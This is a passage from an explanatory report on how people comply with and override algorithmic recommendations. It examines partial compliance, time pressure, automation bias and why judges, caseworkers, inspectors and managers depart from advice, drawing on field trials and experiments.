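If the exclusion restriction and monotonicity both hold, showing the recommendation changes neither the decision nor the outcome in any case where the caseworker would have made the recommended decision without seeing it. Showing the recommendation therefore can't reduce the number of jobseekers who both receive the recommended decision and find work, which evaluators can check by counting.

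In the version of the office with a 20-point gain among compliers, this number is 300 in the silent group and 360 in the group that sees the recommendation, so the data pass the check. A fall from 300 to 230 would mean that at least one assumption was wrong, since chance would rarely produce a fall that large. Passing is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the extra 60 jobseekers are compliers and could hide a modest harm to the 600 who would have received the recommended decision anyway.

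### Following part of the advice

So far, each recommendation has counted as either followed or not. In Sierra Leone, researchers had to correct for recommendations that people followed in part. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues built a system that forecasts how much of each medicine a health facility will need and recommends how to divide the national stock (*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2023, the government used it in 5 of the country's 16 districts, which it had selected at random. District and central planners could change the recommended quantities.

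The actual quantities differed little from the recommended ones. Their overlap, defined as 1 minus the average difference between them on a common scale, was 1 in one district and at least 0.89 in the others. Patients' consumption of the allocated products rose by 19%, and by 37% among compliers.

Compliance this high can't explain why one figure is almost twice the other. The first stage was 0.887, and dividing 19% by 0.887 gives only 21%. The two figures come from different estimators, which may explain the gap.

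| | Main estimate | Estimate among compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Two-stage least squares |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| How it became a percentage | Rise in average consumption, divided by the average expected without the system | Percentage rise for each product, then a simple average across products |
| Reported gain | 19% | 37% |

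The first method compares the five districts with a weighted mix of facilities elsewhere that had similar earlier trends. The second is the regression version of dividing by the first stage. The two methods gave almost identical effects, so the gap must come from the last step, converting the effects into percentages.

Chung and colleagues calculated the 37% figure by converting the effect, 0.115 standard deviations, into a percentage of average consumption for each of 36 products and taking the simple average. A facility uses an average of 562 standard paracetamol tablets a month, with a standard deviation of 636, so the effect amounts to a rise of 13%. For salbutamol inhalers, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 14.3, so the same effect amounts to a rise of about 110%. The simple average gives inhalers as much weight as paracetamol. Across all 36 products, the ratio of standard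 deviation to average consumption has a mean of about 3.19, and 3.19 × 0.115 gives the reported 37%.

Applying this conversion to the main estimate of 0.116 also gives 37%, so the two reported gains are roughly the same effect expressed in different ways. Chung and colleagues take the 37% as a sign that complying with the system was generally beneficial, but the difference between 19% and 37% isn't evidence of that.

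#### What an overlap of 0.9 means

The correction would be questionable even with consistent percentages. Chung and colleagues assume that the relation between assignment and compliance is monotonic and linear, and they interpret the result as the effect of a one-unit increase in compliance. A one-unit increase means going from an allocation with no overlap with the recommendation to one that matches it exactly, a change no district is likely to have made.

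The first stage is almost as large as the overlap in the treated districts, which suggests that the control districts were counted as having hardly any overlap. But the old method's allocations would probably resemble the system's in many places, because both methods would send more medicine to a large hospital than to a village health post. If the old allocations overlapped with the system's by 0.6, the true first stage would be only about 0.35, and the estimated effect of a unit of compliance would be about two and a half times as large. This is the same error as mistaking agreement for influence, but with quantities instead of yes-or-no decisions.

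The same overlap can also have opposite effects. Suppose the system recommends 100 boxes of a medicine for each of two clinics, and a pharmacist moves 10 boxes from the first to the second. If both clinics need 100, 10 patients at the first go without and the second has 10 boxes left over. If the pharmacist knows an outbreak has raised the second clinic's need to 110 while the first needs only 90, the change supplies 10 more patients. The planners in Sierra Leone did sometimes change quantities because the system's data were out of date, so the second case is realistic.

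Chung and colleagues also defend the exclusion restriction. They argue that patients and facility staff didn't know about the system, and that assignment changed deliveries only if a district adopted the recommended quantities. This is mostly convincing, but the researchers trained policymakers and frontline workers before the launch, which might have improved stock management in other ways. The safest figure to take from the trial is the effect of deploying the system with its training, and even that is based on only five treated districts.

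### Decisions that depend on each other

The corrections above treat each decision separately, so they can be badly wrong when one decision determines which choices come next. Users who follow half the advice may then get far more or less than half the benefit of following all of it.

Suppose the employment office makes two decisions about each jobseeker, first choosing a course and then a follow-up. Caseworkers usually choose a standard course followed by a month of job-search classes, after which 50% of jobseekers find work. The software recommends an intensive course followed immediately by a work placement, after which 55% do. If a caseworker chooses the intensive course but then assigns job-search classes out of habit, the new skills fade and only 20% find work. After a standard course, the software also recommends job-search classes, so caseworkers make the same second decision whether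 they follow the software or their habit.

Now suppose that caseworkers follow the software at each step with the same probability, independently of what they did before.

| Chance of following each step | In work if benefits were proportional | In work in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 46.2% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| 100% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

When caseworkers follow 50% of the steps the software recommends, the office does worse than either the caseworkers or the software would alone. Caseworkers need to follow about 86% of the steps before the office does better than it did without the software.

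A trial at the 50% level would correctly find that deploying the software reduces employment by about 6 points. Half the jobseekers in the treatment group and none in the control group take the intensive course, so correcting for compliance means dividing by 0.5, which gives a loss of 12.5 points. This is the correct effect of the intensive course when half the caseworkers follow it with the wrong classes, but it is not the effect of full compliance, which would be a gain of 5 points.

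*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives the general argument, using a model of a person who makes a series of decisions, each time following the algorithm with a fixed probability and otherwise doing what they have always done. The algorithm's best plan may lead to situations that the person's usual practice avoids, such as a patient on a new drug that the doctor has never prescribed. The person's habits may work badly there, because they developed for other situations. An algorithm designed on the assumption that people will follow every step doesn't allow for this.

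The paper's example has five states and two decisions, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Old habits score 0.50 and the algorithm scores 0.55. Following the algorithm slightly less than half the time scores about 0.27, and the mixture beats the old habits only when the person follows more than 95% of the recommendations. The paper also proves that, for any level of adherence short of complete, there are problems in which the algorithm's best plan does arbitrarily worse than the old habits. The proof does not establish how often this happens, and it relies on cases where one wrong decision has consequences that last almost indefinitely.

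A mixture of the algorithm's recommendations and the person's old habits can also do better than either alone. If the habits work very well in the situations the algorithm leads to, occasional overrides raise the score above what the algorithm achieves alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that this can happen only if neither the algorithm nor the old habits were the best possible plan.

Where people override recommendations matters more to an evaluator than how often they do. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri show in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the total loss from non-compliance is the sum of the losses at each step. The loss is large at steps where the options differ greatly in value and the person's usual choice is poor, and small elsewhere. In the employment office, departing from the advice after the intensive course loses 35 points, while choosing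 the standard course at the outset loses 5. An average compliance rate across both steps hides this difference. Their model also assumes the exclusion restriction, so it can't account for a recommendation that helps by prompting a second look.

The harm in the employment office comes from following the software at only one of the two steps. If half the caseworkers followed it at both steps and the other half at neither, 52.5% of jobseekers would find work, as proportional dilution predicts. If an office can't get caseworkers to follow every step, it might therefore do better to let them accept or reject the whole plan at the start.

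## How time pressure affects whether advice is followed

Time pressure could plausibly either lower or raise compliance with advice. A caseworker with a full waiting room may never open the recommendation, or may read it and ignore it because it means extra work. Alternatively, the caseworker may accept it unchecked because agreeing with the software is the quickest way to finish the case. That would also increase automation bias, which means following a system's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed.

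Both could happen in the same office, because time pressure can affect whether people notice the advice, whether they check it and whether they carry it out. Whether they carry it out depends on which option is less work. In the invented employment office, sending someone to training might take a phone call and two forms, while refusing it means closing the file. On a busy afternoon, caseworkers might follow nearly every recommendation against training and very few in favour, and the overall compliance rate might not change. Clinicians using the lung-ventilation tool were already much less willing to start a protocol than to adjust a setting, and a full ward would probably widen that gap.

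Hurried people also make more mistakes on their own, so there are more mistakes for good advice to correct. Time pressure can therefore raise the first stage without making people more willing to follow advice.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others.

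The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice. They divided how far an expert's second estimate moved from the first by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate, so 0 means the expert did not change the estimate and 1 means the expert fully adopted the AI's. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

This formula ignores the direction of the change. An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and then says 20% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. Two estimates made two weeks apart will differ a little anyway, and hurried ones probably differ more, so part of the rise could be noise. But in a regression that accounts for direction, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

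*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same reliance figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but they appear to come from the same 560 estimates, so they don't count as a second confirmation. It also reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

Automation bias was no more frequent despite the greater reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for one kind of DNA sequencing, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as the AI's was. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates (7%), 19 under time pressure and 19 without it. In these cases, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the sample is too small for a firm conclusion about this difference.

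The experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. In 560 estimates, they crossed the 25% line to side with the AI only 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and created 38. They moved about halfway towards the AI's number, but a move of that size doesn't always cross the line. An expert who first says 45%, sees 15% and settles on 30% is still above it. The reliance score therefore overstates the AI's influence on what the laboratory would do next. However, the 560 estimates include cases where the expert and the AI were on the same side from the start, so the count of 67 doesn't show how often experts refused to switch when they and the AI started on opposite sides.

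The AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The larger reduction under time pressure could easily be due to chance.

### When agreeing is the fastest way to finish

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a much bigger effect on the acceptance of poor advice. Their 316 online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked with timers on the screen, which suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, and others without. Chance also decided whether they saw the AI's recommendation immediately, after giving a first answer, or never. (A further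 group got a mixture.)

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Matched poor advice without timers | Matched poor advice with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | | |
| Advice immediately | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The accuracy score gives half marks for choosing the inferior medicine, and "poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best one. Among people who saw the advice immediately, the timers raised the rate of matching poor advice by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Some of this increase may be coincidental, because hurried people without AI also made more mistakes, and some of those would have matched the AI's.

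The AI seems to have been more useful under time pressure. Its advantage over working alone grew from 11 points to 23, because the timers hurt the performance of people without AI far more than that of people with it. The exact increase is uncertain because the groups without AI were only half the size of the others. Hurried users' higher rate of accepting bad advice therefore doesn't prove that they would be better off without the tool.

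*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid's advice and did at least as well as the aid. The follow-up suggests that time pressure helps only when people are searching for something hard to find.

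In programming, following the AI can save hours. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 freelance developers built web applications in either one hour or four, using whatever AI tools they liked. Those with one hour reused the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and they rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%).

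The main measure was the share of work steps that the AI saved. To estimate it, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model reconstruct how an average person would have done the same work unaided. The score was 0.45 with the short limit and 0.31 with the long one (p = 0.018). The fraction of code that came from the AI, a more conventional measure, was 15% with the short limit and 5% with the long one, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.072). The researchers were testing their score, and they assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance. They would presumably have doubted the score if it had shown no difference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than its p-value suggests.

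#### A chatbot that takes time to consult

In a January 2026 working paper, Shaw and Nave report an experiment in which people under time pressure followed a chatbot's advice less often. They gave 485 participants reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They randomly assigned each participant either 30 seconds per puzzle or no time limit. Participants opened the chat in 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without it, and wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

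Under time pressure, people's compliance with correct advice fell more than their compliance with incorrect advice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers also counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some people who appear to have rejected correct advice may have been too slow to enter it.

This result may differ from the one with the alien puzzles because the advice took longer to get. In the puzzle experiment, the recommendation was already on the screen, and copying it was faster than solving the puzzle. In this experiment, people had to open a chat and read the reply while the clock ran. Time pressure may therefore raise compliance when following the advice is the quickest option and lower it when getting the advice takes time. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied how long it took to get the advice.

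### More mistakes for the advice to correct

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw some pairs for 2 seconds, some for 5 and some for 10. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, and they had no time limit for responding.

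| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed more answers when they had seen the faces only briefly, but their first answers also contained more errors. Assuming they were about equally accurate on the pairs that the system got right and wrong, their first answers disagreed with it in roughly 35% of trials at 10 seconds and 39% at 2 seconds, and they switched in about 42% and 45% of those disagreements. If the switching rate had stayed at 42%, the share of changed answers would still have risen from 14.8% to about 16.5%, which is more than half of the actual increase. Hua and colleagues make the same point without quantifying it.

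The researchers had predicted that hurried participants would also accept more of the system's errors, but they found no significant evidence of this. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, and accuracy on those trials fell by 44% after the advice at 2 seconds and by 31% at 10 seconds, so the experiment can't rule out the predicted effect.

### Advice that arrives too late

Advice is harder to follow when it comes after the user has decided, as happened at Penda Health when early alerts appeared after the patient had gone to the pharmacy. In the alien experiment, under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the advice were less likely to match poor advice than people who saw it immediately. Swaroop and colleagues also describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues that separated the time before a first answer from the time to reconsider it. Shortening the first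 period had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the second usually reduced it, so people tended to keep their first answer.

Delaying a recommendation until people have given their own answer can help those who copy too readily. On hard, timed alien puzzles, the half of participants whose answers most often matched poor advice scored 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. This comes from an exploratory analysis of the group that saw some recommendations before answering and some after.

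In these experiments, though, users could change an answer with a click, and nobody else knew their first answer. A caseworker who has already told a jobseeker that the course starts on Monday has to ring back, explain and cancel the place to follow a late recommendation against it. If that takes 15 minutes and each client normally gets 10, it uses up the time for one and a half other clients. Asking users for a private first answer may make them think, but when the advice arrives after they have told the client, the main effect is that following it takes more time.

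When advice arrives too late to use, an ordinary log records it as an override. Suppose that 30 of 100 recommendations reach caseworkers after they have told the client their decision, and that they follow 3 of those 30 and 35 of the other 70. Compliance is 38% overall but 50% when the advice is on time. Persuading caseworkers to trust the software would do little about the late cases, but faster software might help. To distinguish late advice from rejected advice, evaluators need to record both when the recommendation appeared and when the user committed to a decision.

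Evaluators estimating the software's effect shouldn't drop cases where the recommendation arrived late from only the treatment group. Software is often slowest when the office is busiest, so the remaining cases would come disproportionately from quiet periods, while the control group would still include every period. If the software also runs in the control group without showing its recommendations, and records when each would have appeared, evaluators can exclude late cases from both groups.

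### From a countdown to a crowded workplace

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many specimens to assess, not because each one has a time limit. They can spend longer on a doubtful case and make up the time on easy ones. A fixed countdown prevents this, so it may exaggerate how much time pressure reduces checking on the cases that need it most.

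Laboratory experiments may also understate how often busy people ignore advice. Most of them put the recommendation in front of the participant, whereas the Swiss caseworkers left most of their predictions unopened. So although these experiments are good at detecting unchecked acceptance, they often miss advice that nobody reads. Changing an answer in them also takes almost no work, so they can't show what happens when following the advice means ordering a test or filling in a form.

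*Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (Morton, Santillo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 clinicians about software that uses a breath test result to recommend asthma treatment. Some clinicians doubted the software's short recommendations because they gave no reasons. The researchers added explanations, but noted that clinicians in busy settings may not have time to read optional background information. A longer message could therefore persuade clinicians who have time to read it but put off those who don't. The study measured neither workload nor compliance, so this remains a guess.

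Comparing the same people on busy and quiet days can understate the effect of time pressure, because habits formed under pressure may persist after it eases. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast after it was gone. In this design, the timers raised the rate of matching poor advice only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant. Staff who learn to skim recommendations in a busy winter may likewise keep skimming them in a quiet spring.

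A randomised trial that records workload can at least show whether the software has more influence at busy times. Suppose half the cases in the employment office fall on busy days:

| | Agreement, recommendation hidden | Agreement, recommendation shown | First stage | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 66% | 74% | 8 points | 24% |
| Busy days | 54% | 66% | 12 points | 26% |

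The software changed more decisions on busy days, even though agreement with its advice among caseworkers who had it fell from 74% to 66%. Caseworkers were about as responsive to the advice as before, but without the software they made more decisions that differed from it, so there were more for it to change. A manager who looked only at the fall in agreement would wrongly conclude that caseworkers were ignoring the software. Whether the extra influence helped jobseekers depends on how good the advice was, so the office should compare outcomes in the same four groups.

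The office would need far more than its 2,000 cases to be sure of this pattern. With 500 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference between the first stages runs from about −4 to 12 points. Even a clear difference might not be due to workload, because busy days may bring different clients. The office would have to vary caseloads at random to find out whether workload was the cause.

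The office also has to measure workload before the caseworker sees the recommendation, because software can change how busy people are. At Penda, for example, visits took longer with the tool. If the office defined a busy day by how late caseworkers finished, slow software would make quiet days count as busy. Counting the appointments already booked that morning avoids this problem.

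## Why users override the AI, and whether they are right to

Users ignore some good advice because they are in a hurry, but they also override recommendations when they have plenty of time. A caseworker who overrides a recommendation about a jobseeker may have seen the software make mistakes, want to keep control of the job, or fear getting the blame. The caseworker may also have a goal that the software doesn't include, or know something about the jobseeker that isn't in the database. A log would record the same override whatever the reason, so an evaluator has to look at when people override and what happens afterwards.

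| Reason for overriding | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Distrust after errors | Overrides rise after users see the software make a mistake, even where it is still reliable |
| Professional autonomy | Users resist the same advice just as much from a colleague, and resist less if they can adjust it |
| Liability | Overrides change when the risk of blame changes, although the software and the cases stay the same |
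| Other goals | Overrides lead to worse results on the outcome the software predicts but better ones on something else, such as travel time |
| Private information | Overrides lead to better results on the very outcome the software predicts |

Asking users why they overrode the AI isn't enough to establish whether they were right to. A caseworker can sincerely believe that an impression from an interview is useful when it has nothing to do with the jobseeker's prospects.

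### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Psychologists have known since Paul Meehl's 1954 review that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered a reason people still don't use them. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even if it was more accurate than they were. In 2018 the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly, which suggests that control matters as well as accuracy. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) also lists agency and control among the causes.

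*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people were more likely to follow identical advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and not from a person. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because the study compared two sources of advice and its participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail. A caseworker deciding whether to override compares the software with their own judgement, which most people favour over anybody's advice. So a preference for algorithms over human advisers doesn't imply high compliance. Aversion is also often stronger among experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), and experts are the usual users of decision-support systems.

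Two large meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that neither attitude is general. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from about 76,000 people and finds a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. It concludes that consumers' resistance depends on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. The other meta-analysis, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, covers 163 studies and was intended to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. Much of this research concerns consumers' attitudes, so it is only a rough guide to what a judge or doctor will do with a recommendation.

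More recent experiments with chatbots show little initial aversion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had advisers argue for one of two answers to a reasoning question. Participants relied on the chatbot 83% of the time and on a human adviser 65% of the time. In another of their experiments, participants who learned after each question whether their final answer was right relied on a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they relied on the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and on the wrong one 48% of the time, so they did not detect the bad adviser.

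Errors make users distrust an AI only if the users find out about them. A caseworker who learns a year later, if ever, whether a jobseeker found work has little chance to develop this distrust, except when a recommendation is obviously absurd. If caseworkers in such an office often override the AI, they probably have another reason.

People can also depart from advice without being averse to it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that AI models had produced in 2024, and could revise their own. Only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, but on average only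 about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

People treat human advice in much the same way, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their first judgement. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people give an algorithm's forecast only slightly more weight when it is more informative. Someone who always settles halfway between their own judgement and the forecast will end up too far from good forecasts and too close to bad ones.

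### Avoiding blame

If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can cite the software's recommendation as an excuse only if it favored release. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations made certain decisions less risky for the judge, apart from any information they provided.

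Elections provide a more direct test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance may have protected the judges more than the public.

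Blame can also lead people to use software in ways its designers didn't intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied a system in the Swiss canton of Fribourg that predicted how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed. Its purpose was to direct caseworkers' efforts towards people at risk of long unemployment. Caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients, and the main sample covers 3,183 jobseekers. The caseworkers instead put more effort into clients whose predicted spell was short, and those clients then left unemployment even sooner.

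Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers put extra effort into apparently easy clients because a favourable prediction removes an excuse for failure. If such a client is still unemployed months later, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary what supervisors could see. A further experiment could test it by hiding the predictions from supervisors in a random half of cases. If the explanation is right, the extra effort on easy clients should shrink in those cases.

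### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

An evaluator who knows why people override the AI may still find it hard to tell whether the overrides help. In bail decisions, for example, nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Despite this gap, harsh and lenient overrides were almost equally common, because the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases.

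Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. This doesn't prove that the overrides were mistakes, because they could reflect a difference in values rather than skill. A judge could agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but want to release more people.

To set this difference aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will release the same 80 people, so the misconduct rate will be the same. A judge who picks a different 80 will have a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm if the judge predicts better, and a higher one if the judge predicts worse.

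The algorithm's rate is hard to calculate because outcomes are missing for the defendants the judge detained. Suppose the judge released 70 of the 80 low-scoring defendants and detained the other 10. If we assume those 10 would have behaved like the 70, we will probably overestimate the algorithm's performance, because judges tend to detain people who look dangerous in ways the score doesn't capture.

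But cases reach judges more or less at random within a shift, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their results show what happens as the release rate approaches 100%. With invented figures:

| Share of low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 17% |

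The algorithm would therefore have had a misconduct rate of 17%. If 20% of the 80 people the judge released committed misconduct, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking added 3 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues repeated this extrapolation at many cutoffs to match each judge's release rate. Many judges released almost all low-scoring defendants, so little extrapolation was needed. Without it, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

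The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The shares of judges account for chance variation between them, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use in deciding whose discretion to restrict.

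#### What the better judges knew

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the available data. To find out whether private information explained the difference in results, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the data available to the first. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so they must have been using something useful that it lacked. The worse judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that they added mostly noise.

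Some of that noise came from recent events. The worse judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and misconduct rates did not detectably improve. In a survey, these judges also placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

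These results depend on the assumption that preventing misconduct is the judges' only legitimate goal. The law in that city does limit judges to that goal, and the findings were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The method wouldn't work as well for decisions with several legitimate goals, such as criminal sentencing.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that parolees reoffended less when parole officers overrode the algorithm's recommendation and chose stricter supervision. This doesn't show that the officers chose the right people, because stricter supervision might have reduced reoffending just as much among other parolees.

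### Restaurant inspectors with other goals

Inspectors choosing which restaurants to visit must consider travel and overdue visits as well as hygiene, so they might be right to frequently override an algorithm that predicts only violations. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, tested this in a large American city in early 2016. Inspectors first listed the restaurants they intended to visit. One algorithm then ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more elaborate one also used data from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled the top choices from all three sources into one list and asked inspectors to work down it.

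Restaurants that only the inspectors ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, weighted by seriousness, and those chosen by either algorithm averaged about five more. But inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% and 29% of the two algorithms' choices.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many violations inspectors missed by overriding the algorithms. Inspectors made about 227 visits to restaurants that only one method had ranked highly, and found about 8.0 weighted violations per visit. If they had gone to all the algorithms' choices first and filled the remaining visits from their own lists, they would have found about 11.3 per visit, or 40% more. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as those they visited. Nobody inspected the skipped restaurants, and if inspectors avoided them because they were clean,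 the true difference was smaller.

When the city asked why they hadn't kept to the list, inspectors most often said that it ignored distance. The records don't support this as a full explanation, because an unvisited restaurant chosen by the algorithm was often closer than the one they went to next. The inspectors also didn't do noticeably better on overdue visits, serious violations or popular restaurants. The restaurants they visited had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 172 days for those they skipped. In the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) accept that inspectors were partly considering other goals, but find that the overrides didn't improve the results.

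Aversion to algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, because inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants to the list but not that an algorithm had chosen them. They may have relied on their own rules of thumb about which restaurants commit violations. The restaurants they ranked highly had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices. The pilot also can't rule out that inspectors simply preferred their own plans.

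### What managers knew in Peru

In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers got better results than an algorithm when assigning cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compares two ways of distributing cases to legal analysts in 2023. Some analysts, chosen at random, received a list from an algorithm designed to finish as many cases as possible while balancing workloads, and the others received cases from their managers. To keep the two sets of cases similar, the agency had the algorithm make lists for everyone, then erased the control group's lists and let managers redistribute those cases.

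The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases in the managers' group and 37.8% in the algorithm's group. (The paper gives 40.4% as the control group's rate, but that is the average of both groups.) The algorithm lowered timely completion by 5 percentage points after adjustment for differences between cases and analysts. The evidence for a loss is moderate (p = 0.07 in the researchers' randomisation test).

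Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, who were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive one. Under the algorithm, the gap was 3 points. Almost all the lost completions were in complex cases, where the completion rate fell by about 9.5 points, compared with 1 point in simple cases. The difference between these two declines is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that managers were using information the algorithm lacked.

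Some of that knowledge, though, was in the agency's records, which listed each analyst's years of experience, so a better algorithm could also have matched complex cases to experienced people. The managers may also have known who writes well or works reliably under pressure, which is harder to put in a database. The experiment can't show how much of the managers' advantage would remain against an algorithm that used the agency's records.

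The experiment also doesn't measure the value of overrides, because managers had either full control or none. Letting them correct the algorithm's lists might have combined balanced workloads with better matching, or they might have made the wrong corrections. A separately randomised part of the experiment didn't change how cases were assigned and only showed analysts suggested completion dates. Showing these dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

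### When more compliance is worse

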